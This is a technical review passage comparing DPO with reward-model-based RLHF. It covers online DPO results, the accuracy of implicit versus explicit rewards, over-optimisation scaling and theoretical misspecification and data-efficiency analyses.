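| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
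| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO uses an explicit judge here but no fresh samples, so comparing it with online DPO isolates the effect of fresh samples. On each of the four benchmarks, offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement over the starting model, and the rest came from updating the samples during training.

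Online DPO and GRPO used the same judge, and both used fresh samples. Online DPO was slightly ahead on maths and clearly ahead on AlpacaEval, while GRPO was ahead on Arena-Hard. Neither method was consistently better, so it is hard to attribute offline DPO's deficit to the DPO loss.

Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as online DPO on most of these tests. On maths, the samples could be up to 100 steps old with no clear loss in accuracy, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about light shuffling. Developers can therefore generate many responses in parallel while training continues. On chat, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable, though 100 steps was about three passes through the 1,000 prompts.

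Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, and their error margins don't include the variation between training runs. The reward model also favoured long answers, so responses to chat prompts grew longer during online training. The researchers tried to limit this by using a length-corrected score to choose the final checkpoints.

In their tests across tasks, online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though it used fresh samples and an explicit reward model. When they trained on chat and maths together, scoring chat with the reward model and maths with the answer checker, Math500 accuracy was 57.3% and the Arena-Hard score was 57.1, both higher than after training on chat alone. Having a reward model is therefore not enough to make a policy good at everything. The training prompts also have to cover the tasks that matter, and the reward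 model or answer checker has to be reliable on each of them.

### The judge returns

Both sides of the dispute can cite online DPO. It uses the original DPO loss or a close variant, and with fresh samples it roughly matches reinforcement learning. DPO's defenders can therefore say that merging reward learning and policy training into one loss does no great harm. But critics can say that the developers put back the component DPO had removed, because the fresh pairs have to be labeled. Guo and colleagues labeled them with a much larger language model, Tang and colleagues with a preference model trained on the original pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues with a reward model and an answer checker.

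Online DPO is also less simple than offline DPO, because the policy has to generate text throughout training and a judge has to evaluate it, though it still needs no value function. A prompted judge can be easier to adjust than a reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted their judge to prefer very short answers, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, without any new preference data. Human raters' average score fell too, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the starting model's 3.19.

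Models other than a conventional reward model can also act as the judge. *D2PO* (2024) tests discriminator-guided DPO, in which a discriminator model labels new responses from the policy. It compares three discriminators: a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, a separate model trained with DPO on the original preference data, and the policy itself. The discriminators that used DPO judged responses by their likelihoods.

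The reward model and the separate DPO model worked about equally well overall. Using the policy as its own judge failed on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, but worked best on the fourth. The suggested reason for the failures is that the policy trains on its own mistaken labels, which makes it a worse judge. The tests were small, and some used artificial tasks such as writing text with many nouns. They suggest that training the judge separately from the policy matters more than whether its reward is explicit or implicit.

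## 2024 to 2025: how well DPO's implicit reward judges new responses

In the D2PO experiments, a separate DPO model judged new responses about as well as a conventional reward model, but the tests were small. Larger studies have tested one version of the critics' objection, that DPO's reward has the wrong form, by measuring how often each kind of reward ranks two responses correctly. Explicit reward models are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data, by about 3 points in one broad comparison, though implicit rewards sometimes do better when the subject changes. It is much less clear that a less accurate implicit reward means a worse policy.

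### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model on the same preference pairs, starting from the same models. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The researchers tested each reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, which included summaries and answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A reward ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response the higher score, so random guessing would get 50% right.

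The table shows accuracy for each starting model, averaged over the three training sets.

| Starting model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward and an explicitly trained reward model performed about equally well on data similar to their training data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and 7 at most. They tuned the two methods separately on UltraFeedback, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

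However, when the dataset changed, accuracy fell by about 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for the implicit ones, far more than the gap between the two. A developer who trains an explicit reward model can still expect it to misjudge a third of unfamiliar pairs.

The datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward in both tests. The second test resembles online training, where the policy's responses drift away from those in the preference data.

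There were exceptions. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit reward model on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the implicit reward averaged 60.1%, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. With either of the other training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 or 7 points. None of the training sets focused on code or reasoning.

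### DPO models on reward-model benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) offers a wider but less controlled comparison. It evaluated more than 80 models, including many chat models trained with DPO, whose implicit rewards it used to judge responses. The table compares two explicit reward models (ArmoRM and Starling) with two DPO models.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference data |
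|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling reward model, 34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO, 70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat, 14B | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

The last column covers test sets from earlier preference datasets, such as Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. DPO models did little better than guessing on these sets, and some did worse. Some explicit reward models had trained on pairs from the same sources, but Starling's reward model had not, so familiarity with the data can't fully explain the difference.

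Some DPO models did well on hard chat comparisons, where the worse response can look good but answer a slightly different question. On one group of these pairs, Qwen's DPO model was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the reward model ArmoRM and 31.3% for Starling's reward model.

These models differed in base model and training data, and their developers had built the DPO models as chatbots rather than judges, so RewardBench can't show how much the form of the reward matters. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, has the same problem. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4 on it, while an explicit reward model built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 64.7, and a newer version of that reward model averaged 68.0.

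Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report the opposite in *RM-Bench*, where DPO models did better than comparable explicit reward models. The better and worse responses in this benchmark usually come from the same model, GPT-4o, and the worse one may contain only a subtle error.

One of their examples suggests a possible reason. An explicit reward model scored a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. A reward that adds up log-ratios token by token might be more sensitive to such a change, but this sensitivity can also be a weakness.

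### What one training step does to other responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigate why the two kinds of reward generalise differently despite having the same data, loss and starting model. An explicit reward model computes a hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a list of numbers summarising the prompt and response, and takes its dot product with a trained vector $u$ to get the reward, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities the network assigns to the response's tokens.

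Suppose that a training step uses a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. How does it change the reward for another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$? To get a readable answer, Razin and colleagues held the hidden representations fixed and trained only the last layer. For the explicit reward, the change is then

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

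where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the same kind of weight as in DPO's gradient, large when the model has the pair the wrong way round. The new response gains reward if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, so a response can gain even if it shares no words with the chosen one.

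For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{l,<l}} \big\rangle \Big]$$

This compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $l$ in the training responses. The subscripts $<k$ and $<l$ mean the text before that position. Each comparison has a coefficient $\rho_{k,l}$ between −2 and 2 that depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same but can be negative if they differ, and it tends to be negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place. Synonyms often are, so raising the reward of one can lower that of the other.

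For example, suppose annotators prefer the one-word answer "yes" to "no", and the model currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.2. Suppose also that each answer's hidden representation is a single number for how strongly it expresses agreement. The table shows the change in each reward after one training step, omitting constant factors.

| Response | Representation | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
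|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| no (rejected) | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| certainly | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| nope | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward rises for "certainly" and falls for "nope", although neither was in the training pair. The implicit reward falls by the same amount for both. The training step raises the network's score for "yes" by 1 and lowers its score for "no" by 1. Because "yes" was more probable than "no", making the probabilities sum to 1 again lowers every word's log-probability by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

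### The single-token theorem

Razin and colleagues turned this pattern into a theorem. It assumes that:

- training leaves the hidden representations fixed,
- every response in the training data is a single token,
- both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly,
- the learning rate is below a certain limit, and
- the test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in training.

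Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts and however good the representations are. The explicit reward does better if the representations are well organised. It eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the vector $u^*$ ranks correctly. This is the shortest vector that scores each chosen training response at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

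The first assumption is crucial. The earlier analysis of likelihood displacement, which Razin also led, made the opposite simplification by letting the hidden state change and ignoring changes to the token vectors. In that analysis, training a model to prefer "yes" over "no" would also raise the score of "certainly" if its vector resembles that of "yes". Real training changes both the hidden state and the token vectors, so an implicit reward's accuracy on new words won't necessarily be at chance. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

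### The paraphrase test

Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it. They wrote four responses of each kind, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". Both rewards ranked these responses perfectly, even on prompts held out from training.

The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 1.00, while the implicit reward's fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

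Those figures are far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the implicit reward must have learnt a pattern that favours the wrong responses. The exact wording may be partly responsible, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing responses in the training data. A reward that had learnt to mark down "My" would mark down the agreeing paraphrases too. This fits the explanation about tokens, and the explicit reward could have made the same mistake but didn't. But the shared wording also makes the test unusually harsh, and ordinary paraphrases probably wouldn't reverse the ranking almost every time.

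### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ran a larger experiment on six chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and separately on 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers from RewardMATH, a maths dataset. For testing, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase UltraFeedback's responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy across the six models, with three training runs for each.

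| Test pairs | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Trained on maths: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
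| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on every version of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The figures support this only indirectly, because the explicit reward already led by 10.6 points on the original responses. Paraphrasing left that lead almost unchanged at 10.8 points, and translation reduced it to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test pairs also involve a change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. On that view, the implicit reward's deficit on the original responses also comes from its sensitivity to wording.

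The 10.6-point gap is also much larger than anything Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Lin and colleagues made one or two passes through roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, while Razin and colleagues made five passes through 2,000 pairs, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of them correctly. An implicit reward may depend more on particular words when it is trained on few examples. If so, the smaller gap is the better estimate for large preference datasets.

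When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better on average. After chat training, the implicit reward averaged 72.0% on the maths and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward. After maths training, neither did much better than guessing on other subjects, except on code, where the implicit reward led by 14 points.

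The cause of this advantage is unknown. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ in only one or two tokens, so sensitivity to individual tokens may help there, as it may have in RM-Bench. The maths results are harder to interpret. On the same RewardBench pairs, the implicit reward was 22 points ahead after chat training and 47 points behind after maths training. People wrote the correct answers in that test and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, so differences in style may affect both scores.

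Razin and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether other differences between the rewards could explain the results. An explicit reward based on the average representation of all the response's tokens, rather than the last token's representation, behaved like the ordinary explicit reward. An implicit reward without a reference policy behaved like the ordinary implicit one. So the gap doesn't seem to come from using intermediate tokens or from subtracting the reference log-probability.

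The scalar head doesn't seem to be essential either. In another variant without one, the network is given the prompt and response and asked whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" serves as the reward. After chat training, this variant reached 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. The important difference seems to be whether the reward depends on how likely the network is to write the response.

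In the experiments, explicit rewards are usually more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards on new responses to familiar kinds of prompt. But explicit rewards also lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data, and on a new subject either kind can be more accurate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) goes further than these results support when it treats the generalisation finding as a general weakness of DPO and rates classic RLHF's generalisation to unfamiliar data as "strong".

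*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers can also use the implicit reward's token-by-token form to score each step of the reasoning, after training it using only labels for whether whole answers are correct. Conventional step-level reward models need people or programs to label the individual steps.

### Judging without being able to write

Lin and colleagues mention another possible reason for the implicit reward's lower accuracy. Its network has to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Generating them may be harder, and that difficulty could make the network less accurate at recognising them.

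Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion and training raises it to one in a billion, while the probabilities of incorrect answers stay the same. The correct answer now has the higher implicit reward by $\beta \log 1000$, or $6.9\beta$, but the policy will almost never write it. In general, an implicit reward can score every correct answer above the incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. This factor can be very large when $\beta$ is small, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the policy also learns to write correct answers.

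The experiment is more convincing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each one once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one can be hard. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each paired with a correct and an incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the explicit reward was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit reward 99.3%. The same implicit models produced no correct routes when asked to write one for each training and test network.

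At least on this task, the implicit reward did not judge answers poorly even though the model could not generate them. This result doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' separate argument that two-stage training produces better policies because judging is easier than generating.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Plain DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues asked in the DPO paper whether it could still over-optimise. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's performance rises and then falls, much as performance does when a policy is trained against an explicit reward model.

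They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them reaches a set size. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With a light KL penalty, the 6.9B models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

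The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO over-optimised less than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument for IPO better than the informal tests of 2023 did. The curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted DPO's win rates well, although a quadratic in the same measure of distance fitted them about equally well.

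The policies over-optimised for length, especially the smaller ones, whose implicit rewards tracked response length more closely. But a length-corrected version of DPO also got worse as its KL divergence grew, so long answers can't be the only problem.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's over-optimisation to its loss, which many policies can minimise, including some that favour responses nobody compared. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model, as it can with one.

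### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Developers could stop DPO before the decline begins, but its training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between a policy's win rate and the accuracy of its implicit reward. The loss didn't predict the win rate well either. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' offline policies ranked the original pairs better than online policies did but wrote worse responses.

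This weakens the inference that DPO trains worse policies because its implicit reward is less accurate. An accuracy test covers only some pairs of responses, usually written by other models, while a policy's quality depends on which of all possible responses it makes most likely. The Hamiltonian-cycle models are an extreme case. Their accuracy at judging responses was 99.3%, but they generated no correct answers. Lin and colleagues write that the quality of the implicit reward directly implies how good the policy is, which would be true if the reward were right about every possible response.

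Accuracy is an incomplete measure for explicit reward models too. Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model was clearly better in direct tests but improved the PPO policy only slightly. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards usually separated the two responses more widely, relative to the overall spread of scores. Earlier proofs by Razin and others show that small differences in reward can slow reinforcement learning, so an explicit reward could be more useful for PPO even when it ranks no more pairs correctly than an implicit one.

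The accuracy of an implicit reward matters more directly when developers use it to label new responses. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then having it generate eight responses to each new prompt. Either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward scored the responses, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst. The initial DPO run raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

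The rest of the procedure was the same, so the gap of nearly 3 points comes from the judge. This result is for one small model, and the D2PO experiments showed no such overall advantage for explicit rewards. The disadvantage of an implicit judge may depend on how far the new prompts and responses are from its training pairs, in which case it would be largest in general use.

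## 2024 to 2026: when one-stage and two-stage training give different policies

The proof that DPO and two-stage training reach the same policy assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy. Between 2024 and 2026, several theoretical papers analyzed what happens when it can't, or when it can but there is too little data to learn from. Either method can produce the better policy, depending on whether the policy network or the reward model is more limited.

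### One setting for two prompts

Suppose a model can answer each of two prompts with a long response, *a*, or a short one, *b*. The first prompt asks for a proof, and *a*'s reward is 3 points higher than *b*'s. The second asks for a date, and *a*'s reward is 1 point lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer *a* 95% of the time on the first prompt and 27% of the time on the second. The reference policy picks each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

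A flexible policy can treat the prompts separately. Its best log-odds of *a* against *b* are 3 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and both training methods arrive at these values. But suppose the policy is too simple to tell the prompts apart, so it has to use the same log-odds for both.

With an accurate reward model and two equally common prompts, two-stage training optimizes the policy for average reward minus the KL penalty. Choosing *a* gives an average reward (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point higher than choosing *b*, so the best log-odds of *a* over *b* are 1.

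DPO's loss is instead lowest when the policy's implicit reward predicts the overall share of the annotators' comparisons that *a* wins. If half the pairs come from each prompt, *a* wins 61% of them, and the log-odds are 0.45. If 90% of the pairs come from the second prompt, *a* wins only 34%, and the log-odds are −0.68.

The table shows the results when both prompts are equally common in use. The last column is the average reward minus the KL penalty, counting the reward of *b* as 0.

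| Policy | Log-odds of *a* | Probability of *a* | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two-stage training | 1 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| DPO, balanced pairs | 0.45 | 0.611 | 0.586 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs from the second prompt | −0.68 | 0.337 | 0.283 |

DPO improves on the reference policy when the pairs are balanced, though less than two-stage training does, but it makes the policy worse than it was before training when the pairs are unbalanced.

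The shortfall on balanced pairs arises because DPO's loss averages probabilities, while two-stage training averages rewards. The reward gap on the first prompt is three times as large as on the second. But the first prompt's 95% is 45 points above an even split and the second's 27% is 23 points below it, so the first prompt counts only about twice as much in DPO's loss. The logistic function compresses large reward gaps, which reduces the influence of strong preferences.

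The larger drop comes from the mix of prompts, and two-stage training avoids it only if the second stage uses a better mix. If the second prompt also made up 90% of that stage, the average reward gap and the log-odds would both be −0.6, almost as bad as DPO's log-odds. A separate reward model lets developers choose the prompts for policy training independently of the labelled pairs. Developers using DPO could also give more weight to pairs from the rarer prompt, which would bring the log-odds back to 0.45.

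Fresh samples wouldn't help here. The policy would keep generating the same two responses, equally often for both prompts, and if the new labels followed Bradley–Terry, online DPO would also converge to 0.45.

### When the best response loses probability

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the general problem. A policy network can express only some implicit rewards. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. With unlimited data, DPO picks

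$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compared responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted chance of $y$ winning is from the true one. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains $r^*$, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, DPO has to compromise, and it makes the smallest errors on the pairs that annotators compared most often. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. In the two-prompt example, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only rewards with the same gap on both prompts.

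Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and three responses in which DPO makes the policy worse. The policy has one adjustable number, $t$. The probabilities of the second-best, best and worst responses are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, so raising $t$ makes the second-best response more likely and the best one less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst. Annotators usually pick the second-best, and DPO raises $t$ to fit their choices.

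The table shows the outcome for $\beta = 1$ when there is enough data for the reward model to be accurate even for the rarely compared pairs.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | DPO | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.664 |
| Second-best | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.091 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

A less extreme imbalance can have the same effect. DPO moves $t$ in the wrong direction once about 65% of comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, it moves $t$ in the right direction, almost as far as two-stage training does when $\beta$ is large.

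Several earlier explanations of DPO's failures don't apply to this example. The reference policy gives every response a probability of a third, so coverage is as good as it can be. The data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact. The example also differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response can lose probability but still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

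Gopalan and colleagues' general results about two-stage training rely on a linear approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy. At DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a policy can move far from the reference policy. The example holds without the approximation, because any positive $t$ lowers the average reward.

### Which part is limited

In both examples, the reward model was accurate and the policy was limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also covers the other three combinations, again assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. The two-prompt example, with balanced pairs, can illustrate all four.

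| Which models can tell the prompts apart | Log-odds, two-stage | Log-odds, DPO | Reward minus penalty, two-stage | Reward minus penalty, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and policy | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Reward model only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.620 | 0.586 |
| Policy only | 0.45 | 3 and −1 | 0.586 | 0.988 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.586 | 0.586 |

DPO's clearest advantage is in the third row. The reward model can fit only one gap to both prompts, and the fitted value is 0.45. The policy could do better, but it is trained only on the reward model's output, so it reproduces the error. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs and reaches the best policy.

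Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for linear reward models. If the best available reward model is off by up to $\epsilon$ on some response, their upper bound on the shortfall of two-stage training includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term can shrink towards zero if developers reduce $\beta$ as the dataset grows, provided the policy class still contains the best policy.

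The tie in the last row holds whenever the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, even if neither can express the true one. If one can express more rewards than the other but neither can express the true one, either method can produce the better policy.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows with a numerical example that online DPO doesn't change the result in the second row. In some cases, such as the last row, online DPO can beat both other methods because it concentrates its accuracy on the responses the policy now writes, while a fixed reward model's accuracy is spread over the old ones. This result assumes that the labels for new responses follow people's true preferences. In practice, this requires new human labels or a very good judge.

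The same paper tested the theory with GPT-2 large, comparing reinforcement learning with online DPO on harmlessness. An existing harmlessness classifier served as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its final layers. Reinforcement learning did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. The second result was partly due to the setup, because online DPO still had access to the true reward. When both were weak, the methods should have tied if they were equally limited, but they didn't. The researchers attribute this to the reward model being too weak.

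### Do large networks have to compromise?

A policy with one adjustable number has to fit some labelled pairs less well in order to fit others better. A language model has billions of parameters, far more than there are labelled pairs, and can usually fit almost every pair in its training set.

Gopalan and colleagues argue that even large models are misspecified, because there are vastly more possible prompts and responses than parameters. No network can therefore represent every reward function, but this doesn't show that a model can't represent the particular policy people want, or how much reward it loses if it can't.

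A large network may still compromise when it generalises. If most training pairs reward short answers, it may write short answers to unfamiliar prompts too, even though it fits the few pairs that reward long ones. A general-purpose assistant depends heavily on this kind of generalisation, so the mix of comparisons in the dataset could matter much as it does in the examples, but the theorems don't quantify the effect.

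The case in the third row of the table may also be uncommon in practice. Reward models usually share the policy's architecture, and even a much smaller one, like InstructGPT's, may be enough if judging a text needs less capacity than writing it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* concludes that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model is. Its argument is about how rewards and policies handle tokens, which also affects how much data each method needs.

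### How much data each method needs

Nika and colleagues compare the methods for a reward model with $d_R$ adjustable numbers and a policy with $d_P$. They assume Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in known features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features apart from normalisation. With $n$ labelled pairs, the shortfall from the best possible average reward is of the order of

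$$\beta D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\;\text{for two-stage training}, \qquad \beta D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\;\text{for DPO}$$

leaving out constants and factors for how well the data cover the features. $D$ is the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy, so $\beta D$ is the cost of the KL penalty.

DPO's second term starts higher than the one for two-stage training but falls faster as data accumulate. If $d_R = d_P = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's term is 1 with 1,000 pairs, compared with 0.32 for two-stage training. The two are equal at 10,000 pairs, and with a million pairs DPO's term is 0.001, compared with 0.01.

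But with a fixed $\beta$, the $\beta D$ term remains. In this analysis, two-stage training can reduce $\beta$ to zero, but a very small $\beta$ makes DPO's second term very large. DPO does best with $\beta$ at about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order. The comparison now depends only on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. If the reward has 100 adjustable numbers and the policy has 10,000, DPO needs 100 times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

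Developers usually train all of a language model's weights, so the reward model and the policy have nearly the same number of trained weights. The numbers would differ greatly if developers froze the network and trained only its last layer. According to Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and response with 4,096 numbers. A reward model would then have 4,096 trained weights, while a policy that chooses among 32,000 tokens would have about 131 million.

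Nika and colleagues also say that two-stage training has the smaller shortfall when there are fewer pairs than parameters, as is usual for language models. Their formulas provide little support for this, because the term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is greater than 1 when $n$ is smaller than $d_R$, and rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the shortfall to at most 1.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that DPO and reward-model training can need different amounts of data even when the models have the same number of parameters. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token before the rest is written. Suppose a response has two tokens and only the second affects the reward. After first token A, the reference policy writes a good second token, worth 2 points, half the time. After first token B, it does so 10% of the time. With $\beta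 = 1$, the best policy raises the odds of A against B to 2.6 times their reference value. The policy therefore has to learn how each first token affects what comes next, whereas a reward model can ignore the first token.

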